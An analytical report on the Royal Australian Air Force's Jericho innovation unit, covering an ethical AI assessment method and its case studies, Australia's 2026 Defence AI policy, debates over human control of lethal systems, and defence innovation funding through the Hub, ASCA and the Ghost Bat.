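| Activity | Training the detector | Storing search footage |
| Ethical issue | It may miss rafts that show a dark underside | Someone could use it to track people who are not in distress |
| Risk to the project | High | Low |
| Action | Film overturned rafts in varied light and seas | Limit access and delete footage after each search |
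| Timeline | Before the next trial | Before the first operational flight |
| Outcome | A measured miss rate for each condition | A log of who has used the footage |
| Responsible person | Lead engineer | Squadron commander |
| Status | Half complete | Not started |

The third row shows a flaw in the design. Under the instructions, the team rates the risk "to the project objectives" of ignoring an issue, not the risk to people. Missing a raft is a risk to both, because a detector that misses survivors has failed. But misuse of the footage could seriously harm people without setting the project back, so a team that followed the instructions literally would give it a low rating.

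A small in-house detector might never need a LEAPP. But if the RAAF bought a detector for a whole fleet, the contractor might have to commit in writing to the overturned-raft tests and explain how it would check a subcontractor's training images.

### Two trials of the method

Two published studies describe the method in use, and Devitt co-wrote both. *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) reports its first formal application. Dianna Gaetjens, on secondment from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, spent about eight weeks studying an imagined command system. It was based on Allied IMPACT, a research prototype that one operator had used to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles in a 2018 exercise. Drawing on documents, expert interviews and a demonstration, she worked through all 20 topics and wrote seven scenarios in which ethical problems arise.

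The exercise identified problems with the imagined system, which would monitor its operator's workload and hold back less urgent information when the operator was under strain. This might help the operator concentrate, but information the system held back could prove vital, and it is unclear whether the operator should then be held responsible for a decision made without it.

Gaetjens and colleagues concluded that Defence needed policies on accountability for decisions made with AI, on training, and on the data behind AI systems. They conceded that they had not had time to examine Defence's existing policies thoroughly, so these conclusions were provisional.

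They called the method "comprehensive and effective" but also had plenty of criticisms:

- The method had too many topics for a small team and no way to pick out the relevant ones.
- Key terms needed definitions, and the tools needed a guidebook with examples.
- The law facet was too narrow, and "accountability" dealt mainly with keeping records and not with who should answer for an outcome.
- Data deserved a topic of its own, and so did people's ability to contest a decision.

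The study used only a modified version of the checklist, so it did not test the risk matrix or the LEAPP. No one examined the same system without the method, so it is unclear how many of the problems an experienced engineer would have found anyway.

The other study, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), concerns Athena AI, a product under development by a Brisbane company of the same name. Athena AI recognises people and objects that a force may not attack, such as civilians, the wounded, people surrendering and buildings with protected symbols, and alerts the operator. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios of hard targeting decisions, which lawyers, ethicists and engineers used to produce a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews this framework every six months. It also kept a risk matrix, which it revisited at each project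 milestone. The team can trace every neural network to its training data and test results.

This is a fuller use of the risk matrix than Gaetjens's and shows that a small company can maintain one throughout a project, but it is not an independent test of the method. Athena's legal and ethical workshops took place in 2019, before the method was published, and some of the method's tools came from the project. The authors include Athena's Stephen Bornstein and two of the people who wrote the method. They report an "ethics-focused culture" but no error rates, and an independent evaluation of how people perform with the system was still to come.

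Athena's error rates matter a great deal because if it fails to recognise a wounded soldier, the operator sees no alert and may take that as permission to fire. Roberson and colleagues recognise part of this problem, since they want operators to learn when to cross-check the AI's output.

### From a workshop report to Defence policy

Defence published the workshop report in February 2021. Air Vice-Marshal Cath Roberts, then head of Air Force Capability, said that applying the report's tools to projects such as the Loyal Wingman, now the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, would help Defence explore autonomy (Australian Department of Defence, 2021). Neither the RAAF nor Boeing, the aircraft's maker, seems to have published an assessment of the aircraft using those tools.

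Defence did not adopt the method as policy at the time. That November, Devitt and Copeland (2022) wrote in *Australia’s Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* that Australia had no AI governance framework specifically for Defence. The federal government's 2024 rules for its own use of AI exempted the defence portfolio, InnovationAus reported in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*.

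Defence-wide rules came in March 2026, more than six years after the workshop. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) covers the department, the Australian Defence Force and the submarine agency, and applies to AI from research to retirement. It requires AI use to be lawful, to follow five principles, and to have controls in proportion to its risks. Under the principles, AI must be accountable, explainable, human-centric, reliable and secure, and designed to limit bias and harm.

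The policy fills much of the accountability gap that Gaetjens and colleagues described. Each AI system must have an Accountable Officer, a named official who answers for its actions and outcomes. When a system moves from one stage to the next, such as from purchase to service, Defence must document who takes over, and the outgoing officer must first explain the system's risks and limits. The Accountable Officer must also make sure users are suitably trained.

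These are binding obligations on staff, but they are internal policy, not legislation. The document sets no penalties and leaves the Defence AI Centre to develop ways of checking compliance.

Several of the principles resemble the workshop's facets, but Defence traces them to the government's 2019 AI ethics framework and its 2024 policy, and the workshop report is not on the list of related documents. The workshop may have influenced the officials who wrote the policy, but there is no sign that Defence formally adopted the method or made any of its three tools compulsory.

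### The argument over human control

In February 2019, before the workshop met, RAAF leaders Air Marshal Davies and Air Vice-Marshal Turnbull told The Strategist that augmented intelligence must end in a decision made by a person. Yet Turnbull also spoke of people responding to "key decisions that the machine will elevate to the human when necessary". On that description, the machine selects which decisions reach a person.

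Devitt and colleagues wrote that having a human make the final decision was "not guaranteed" to manage the risks of increasingly complex systems. People make mistakes by acting and by failing to act, and in a fast engagement their intervention can make matters worse. Some defences have to respond faster than a person can react. Complexity can confuse people even when they have plenty of time, and those who work with a reliable machine may lose the skills they need to overrule it.

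Their best example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. The ship's computer records showed a civilian transponder signal, but several crew members remembered a military one. The crew also reported that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. People made the wrong final decision even though the correct information was on board. The authors suggest that AI might have shown the captain the contrary evidence, but this would have helped only if he trusted the AI and had time to look.

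Suppose an AI recommends 1,000 strikes and is wrong about 50 of them. A human reviewer stops 40 of the mistaken strikes but also rejects 5% of the 950 sound ones, or about 48. Total errors rise from 50 to 58. The reviewer may still be worth having, because preventing 40 wrongful attacks can matter more than losing 48 opportunities. But if months of good performance by the AI lead the reviewer to approve nearly everything, the benefit disappears and the reviewer still takes the blame. Devitt and colleagues call this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

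Visser, writing in 2026, agrees with the RAAF leaders that a person should be in the loop as the ultimate decision-maker. He argues that deciding what matters most, and whether to use force at all, depends on politics and context that a machine cannot settle objectively. He also values human unpredictability because he thinks it can create openings against a better-equipped enemy and is hard for AI to copy. He does not test this last claim, but proposes that the RAAF do so by pitting its operators against AI planners and studying where their decisions differ.

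His position is less strict than it first appears. In one of his scenarios, two F-35 crews lose contact with headquarters and decide to go ahead with a strike, but after they fire, the missile refines its own approach and aim point. He also concludes that a human still pilots a lethal machine "either through programming or direct input". If programming counts, a person could satisfy his requirement months before the attack, without seeing the target.

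Much of the disagreement is about when a person must exercise control. General Angus Campbell, then Chief of the Defence Force, said in 2019 that human discretion was important at some point, but that the point would vary. Australia had told a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons that it controls weapons through nine stages, from design and testing to a review after use. The 2026 policy takes a similar approach. A person must always be accountable but does not have to approve every action. Defence can choose among control models, including human approval, human supervision and "machine-machine teaming".

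The workshop's warning is the stronger argument on safety, because a person at the last step cannot make up for a badly tested system or a misleading display. Accountability is a separate reason to keep people in charge, and the policy addresses it by naming an officer. However, this only determines whom to blame unless the officer has enough knowledge and time to refuse.

### Education and early assurance at Jericho

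Participants at the workshop thought commanders could not lead or trust AI systems without understanding them. In November 2021 the Australian Department of Defence (2021) reported that Jericho Disruptive Innovation had held "AI Fluency" sessions for Air Force Headquarters with the consulting firm Deloitte. Staff from the army, navy and Defence's purchasing group also attended. Gan's example of a useful system was a camera that counts and classifies transport aircraft on the flight line to help staff plan arrivals and loading. The department's account focuses on such opportunities and does not mention bias, errors or when to distrust a system, though the sessions may have covered them.

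By 2025 Jericho had an AI assurance lead, Wing Commander Kate Conroy. AI assurance means gathering evidence that a system is safe, lawful and fit for its use. Wing Commander Moroney, the AI lead, told Cubbage that the team wanted to help small Australian companies with assurance early, so that it would be "already baked in" by the time they were ready to sell to Defence.

Early help makes sense for two reasons. Roberson and colleagues point out that work on responsible design takes time and money, which can deter companies from doing it. They also note that Australia's legal reviews of new weapons, which the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol requires, usually come late in the purchasing process, when the design is hard to change.

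Jericho helps companies build their safety cases and also wants the RAAF to adopt more AI, so someone else should judge whether the evidence is good enough. Jericho does not appear to have published the number of companies it has helped or a completed assurance case for any of their systems.

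## Funding and the path from prototype to service

A prototype such as AI-Search or JabX enters service only when someone agrees to buy it, maintain it and train people to use it. Jericho could build prototypes, but other parts of Defence usually made those decisions. To win them over, the team brought suppliers and users together in 2016 before a purchase began, and in 2019 it proposed giving unfinished products to keen users whose experience might persuade everyone else.

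### The Hawk workshop

The first attempt involved the Hawk 127, a jet in which RAAF pilots train to fly fighters. Australia's new air traffic system required every aircraft to carry ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance broadcast), which transmits the aircraft's precise position. The RAAF was already late, the Hawk had almost no spare room for the equipment, and its manufacturer had warned that an upgrade would be slow and expensive.

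In June 2016 Jericho held a four-day workshop with a design research centre at the University of Technology Sydney. Normally the RAAF would write its requirements alone, publish them and wait for companies to pitch. This time it invited about 20 aerospace companies, from Boeing and Airbus to small Australian firms, and more than 40 people came. They used design thinking, in which participants start with the people who will use a product and try to understand the problem before proposing solutions. An air traffic controller described guiding an aircraft without ADS-B on a stormy night, and a pilot recounted a near miss of less than 50 feet.

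On the last day of the workshop, the companies helped write the requirements. Ziesing reported that the RAAF published the tender within three days and gave companies ten days to answer. In Laird's *Reshaping the Australian Industrial-Government Working Relationship to Enable Integrated Force Design* (2017), Wing Commander Reid counted 16 responses. He was more pleased by the four companies that decided not to bid and told him the workshop had saved them over $2 million in bidding costs. BAE Systems, the RAAF's partner in the workshop, then led a jointly funded prototype phase with four subcontractors.

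"We took the program to this point in three months," Reid told Ziesing, and he estimated that the usual process would have taken most of two years. By then the program had formal approval and prototyping had started. The workshop had sped up the paperwork, but the engineering, installation in the Hawks and safety approval were still to come.

The process carried two risks that neither Ziesing nor Laird discusses. Suppliers who help write requirements can steer them towards their own products, and a ten-day deadline favours companies that took part. Inviting 20 rivals reduces the first risk but not the second.

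No public account seems to record how the ADS-B upgrade ended. BAE Systems (2019) announced that it had finished upgrading all 33 Hawks on time and within budget, but that was a separate program that began in 2014. The announcement lists collision avoidance and simulated radar among the new features, but not ADS-B. The Australian Department of Defence's *Lead-In Fighter Hawk 127 Weapon System* (2020) does not mention the ADS-B upgrade either.

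Reid recommended these fast workshops for cases where the RAAF urgently needed a disruptive technology. The Hawk upgrade was urgent, but ADS-B was an established technology that the RAAF needed to comply with civil rules, so in Reid's terms the workshop was a new way to buy a sustaining innovation.

### A minimal product and four routes

By 2019 Jericho had a more general plan, the adoption concept, which gave disruptive products to early adopters first. In their London slides, Reid and Holt placed a "chasm" between early adopters and the rest of the force. The term comes from technology marketing and refers to the point at which many promising products fail.

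To get across, Jericho would build a minimum viable product, the simplest version that people could use for real work. Selected early users would do their jobs differently with it, and their experience would provide "social proof" for the cautious majority. The results could lead to one of four decisions:

- **Sponsorship.** One of the services could adopt the product.
- **Development.** Jericho could recommend it to the Defence Innovation Hub, the central fund for prototypes.
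- **Assessment.** Jericho could commend it to Defence's capability assessment program for planners to consider.
- **Research.** Jericho could recommend that DSTG investigate it further.

For example, a squadron that flew rescue missions might have wanted AI-Search's raft detector without further changes. The Hub might have paid for the trials with different cameras that Gan had in mind, or DSTG might have studied why the detector missed black rubber on dark water. The RAAF does not appear to have announced which route, if any, the team chose.

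Only sponsorship would put a product directly into service, and it required a willing branch of the military. Reid and three co-authors wrote in a chapter of Jackson (2019), *Design Thinking*, that the RAAF had deliberately placed Jericho outside its normal processes, "with its own funding sources". That arrangement lets a team start work without waiting for a place in the main budget. It helps less once a product is ready for service, because the equipment then needs spare parts, trained operators and safety approvals for years, and those normally come through the processes that the team was placed outside.

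### The wider funding chain

Jericho's plan had to connect with Defence's existing official path from idea to purchase. *Evolution not Revolution* (Layton 2022), a study for a German university's observatory on military AI, describes three stages in that path. The dollar figures below are approximate conversions of the study's euro amounts at mid-2022 rates.

| Stage | Organisation | What it paid for | Budget |
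|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Next Generation Technologies Fund, managed by DSTG | Early work on new technologies and concepts | A$740 million over the decade to 2025–26 |
| Prototype | Defence Innovation Hub | Development, demonstration and evaluation | A$800 million over the decade to mid-2030 |
| Purchase | Capability Acquisition and Sustainment Group | Turning a successful prototype into equipment in service | Set for each project |

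Jericho had at least an indirect link to the first stage, because its partner in the 2019 ethics workshop, the Trusted Autonomous Systems research centre, received its money through the Next Generation Technologies Fund.

The Hub assessed proposals in two rounds, consulting DSTG and the officials responsible for the equipment, and the defence minister approved the spending. But a successful project had no guaranteed buyer. The Hub told companies in its guide that purchases went through "separate processes that you will need to navigate".

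Layton reports that the main criticism of this chain was its division among three organisations with different responsibilities and ambitions. In one of his examples, the Hub put A$7.35 million into an alternative to rigid-hull inflatable boats after the acquisition group had committed A$53.3 million to 41 boats of an existing type. Because of that earlier commitment, even an excellent prototype would have struggled to find a buyer.

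He adds that the organisations' own interests could shape research priorities, so the Hub might develop a technology almost to completion before looking for a military problem it could solve. He also says the Hub was trying to act like a venture capital fund under government purchasing rules designed to avoid risk. Venture capitalists expect most investments to fail and a few to cover the losses, but a public official may have to defend each failure on its own.

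A chain like this can lose good projects even if no single stage is especially harsh. If half of all projects survive each of three hand-overs, only one in eight reaches service. The boat example suggests that some projects failed because of timing and poor coordination rather than because they were the worst ideas.

Layton took several of the critics' views from one newspaper article, and some of the critics had an interest in the outcome, including the head of Northrop Grumman Australia, which sells to Defence, and the chief executive of Trusted Autonomous Systems, who wanted more money for short, high-impact projects. The critics also disagreed about the remedy. One proposal was to align the Hub with the acquisition group, while a former chief defence scientist wanted the Hub better connected to the research fund. The Hub's own advice to companies is stronger evidence of the gap, since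 the Hub had no reason to exaggerate it.

An Australian Army officer argued in *Are We Failing the Government's $1.37 Billion Defence Innovation Strategy?* that centralising innovation in 2016 had drawn attention away from the problems of people in the field and produced vague priorities. Jericho had an advantage on this point because its team worked inside the service that would use its products, but it also added another organisation and another hand-over to the chain.

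### Disruptive aims and sustaining products

Layton's other main criticism was that Defence treated AI as a sustaining innovation. In his phrase, it wanted AI "to do things better, not to do better things". Defence expected AI to save labour, add numbers to a small force and speed up decisions, while the army, navy and air force kept their existing structure. He thought this risky because China might find a disruptive use for AI and suddenly overtake its neighbours. He also acknowledged that pursuing disruptive uses was risky, since Australia would have to adopt unproven force structures.

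This seems at odds with the name Jericho Disruptive Innovation. Layton describes Jericho as more ambitious than Defence. One Jericho team looked for opportunities with outside partners, another built and tested prototypes, and a third tested ideas through war games and deliberate criticism. Jericho wanted people and machines together to create problems for an enemy faster than the enemy could think. The Chief of Air Force, by contrast, told Laird in 2021 that AI would take over "boring menial tasks" and free people for creative work.

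Jericho's products were closer to the chief's vision. AI-Search helped an observer do the same job with fewer misses, and the EDGY photograph sorter saved an image specialist time. JabX could be more disruptive, because regular cargo flights without aircrew could change where the RAAF bases people and how it supplies them, but only if the RAAF reorganised its supply system around the aircraft. If JabX only flew an existing route with one fewer pilot, it would be another sustaining innovation.

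The route into service may help explain the pattern. A squadron that sponsors a product has to fit it into its current work, so it will prefer one that improves that work. A product that makes the squadron's job unnecessary needs a more senior sponsor. The 2019 plan relied on leaders to provide that support but gave them no budget or deadline for it.

### Why the government replaced both funds

In late 2021, the government announced an independent review of defence innovation, led by the former mining executive David Peever. Layton noted that the government still had not released the results by mid-2022. A broader study, the Defence Strategic Review, then concluded that the Hub and the Next Generation Technologies Fund were "no longer fit for purpose", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Government announces most significant reshaping of Defence innovation in decades* (2023).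 Defence planners had once assumed that Australia would have ten years' warning of a major conflict. The government no longer believed this and wanted to buy new technology faster. Its announcement did not include the number of projects that either fund had brought into service.

Their replacement, the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA), opened on 1 July 2023 with a promised A$3.4 billion over ten years. Only A$591 million of this was new, and the other A$2.8 billion or so came from spending that Defence had already planned. The Australian Department of Defence's *The Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator is up and running* (2023) put the first four years at A$748 million, an average of A$187 million a year. Most of the money was therefore promised for later budgets, at an average of about A$442 million a year over the remaining six years.

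ASCA's main change was to begin with a military problem and a likely buyer. For each mission, Defence agrees on a priority problem, writes a problem statement and chooses companies and universities to work on it, since ASCA does not develop technology itself. The Vice Chief of the Defence Force endorses the mission. The officials who would own and buy the equipment take part, and the process includes an agreed path to purchase. ASCA says missions typically last three years, with points at which Defence can stop them if the technology fails, costs too much or no longer meets a need.

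This is a sensible answer to Layton's criticism about prototypes built without a clear problem to solve. It should also prevent a repeat of the boat episode, provided the buyer keeps its commitment when budgets tighten. ASCA still supports the earlier stages of development through two other programs, one for testing new or commercial technology with industry and one for research over three to five years.

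In *Australia’s capabilities accelerator will need to break new ground*, the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney doubted that one body could do all of this, arguing that speeding up existing technology and nurturing disruptive ideas require different skills and cultures. It would have preferred two organisations, as in the United States and Britain, and thought ASCA's place inside the Defence bureaucracy made the job harder.

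Defence uses Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine from Anduril, as its showcase for ASCA. The project moved quickly from a contract in May 2022 to a first prototype in April 2024. But the contract came more than a year before ASCA opened, so Ghost Shark is better evidence for the close partnership between the navy, DSTG and Anduril than for ASCA's selection process.

Black Thorn was the first mission to go through that full process. ASCA launched it in January 2025 (ASCA, 2025), about 18 months after opening. Its goal is to find ways to penetrate and weaken advanced air defences so that Australia can strike at long range. If it takes the typical three years, it will finish around the start of 2028.

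Major General Hugh Meggitt took over as head of ASCA in February 2025. ASCA scheduled its second pitch day of 2026 for 5 October in Perth, where companies and universities would present ideas for decoys, camouflage and other ways to hide Australian forces (ASCA, 2026). A classified briefing in Sydney a month later was to cover how ASCA works and its "future direction" (ASCA, 2026). None of these announcements identifies equipment that an ASCA mission has brought into service.

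### What ASCA meant for Jericho

Jericho stayed in the RAAF when the two funds closed. The Australian Department of Defence's innovation and research strategy, *Accelerating Asymmetric Advantage* (2024), lists Jericho alongside ASCA, DSTG and the innovation teams of the army and navy. It assigns ASCA the most urgent problems across Defence, while each service keeps a smaller innovation area focused on its own people.

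This amounts to a loose division of labour. The strategy directs all the teams to collaborate and creates a committee to coordinate research and innovation across Defence. It does not describe a procedure for passing a Jericho prototype to ASCA. It gives Aladdin, the air-launched delivery drone, as its example of Jericho's work but does not present it as an ASCA project.

No public document appears to record ASCA funding for Jericho, a project shared by the two, or a transfer of staff or work between them. When Moroney listed the AI team's partners in a 2025 interview with Cubbage, he named DSTG, Defence's Data Division and small Australian companies, but not ASCA. The interview was short, so this is weak evidence that the two had no dealings, and some joint work could be classified. Chipman, the former Jericho director, became Vice Chief of the Defence Force, whose role includes endorsing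 ASCA's missions. That might make it easier for Jericho to get a hearing, but it does not provide a budget or a formal hand-over.

The Hub's closure removed one of the four routes in Jericho's 2019 plan. ASCA's program for testing new and commercial technology looks like the nearest replacement. ASCA's missions suit Jericho less well, because they start with a problem senior leaders have chosen, while Jericho often starts with an idea from an aviator or a small company. JabX would have to match one of ASCA's priorities or persuade the RAAF to pay for it. Early help with AI assurance could reduce delays for JabX's suppliers, but would not give them a customer.

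### The Ghost Bat comparison

Boeing Australia and the RAAF began the MQ-28 Ghost Bat project in 2017 to develop an uncrewed jet that could fly alongside crewed fighters. In 2019 and 2020 Boeing put machine-learning software aboard four small test aircraft to let them detect, decide and act during a mission. The full-sized prototype flew in February 2021. By 2022 the partners had spent about A$150 million, Layton estimated, and the government had ordered seven more aircraft.

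Layton describes no role for Jericho in this work, and no public account seems to show that Jericho designed, funded or tested the aircraft. The two efforts shared a partner in Trusted Autonomous Systems, which approved Boeing's machine-learning experiment. The RAAF also linked them by suggesting that the project use tools from the 2019 ethics workshop, but it did so after the prototype had been built, and the suggestion does not make the Ghost Bat a Jericho product.

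The Ghost Bat had a large manufacturer, Boeing, and a service customer from the beginning. In 2020, before the prototype flew, Defence's long-term purchasing plan included roughly A$7.4 billion to A$11 billion for uncrewed combat aircraft, to be bought between 2026 and 2040. Boeing was not guaranteed the work, but Defence had a budget for buying aircraft if the prototype succeeded. JabX has a plausible use in northern Australia, but the RAAF does not appear to have announced a comparable budget for buying it.
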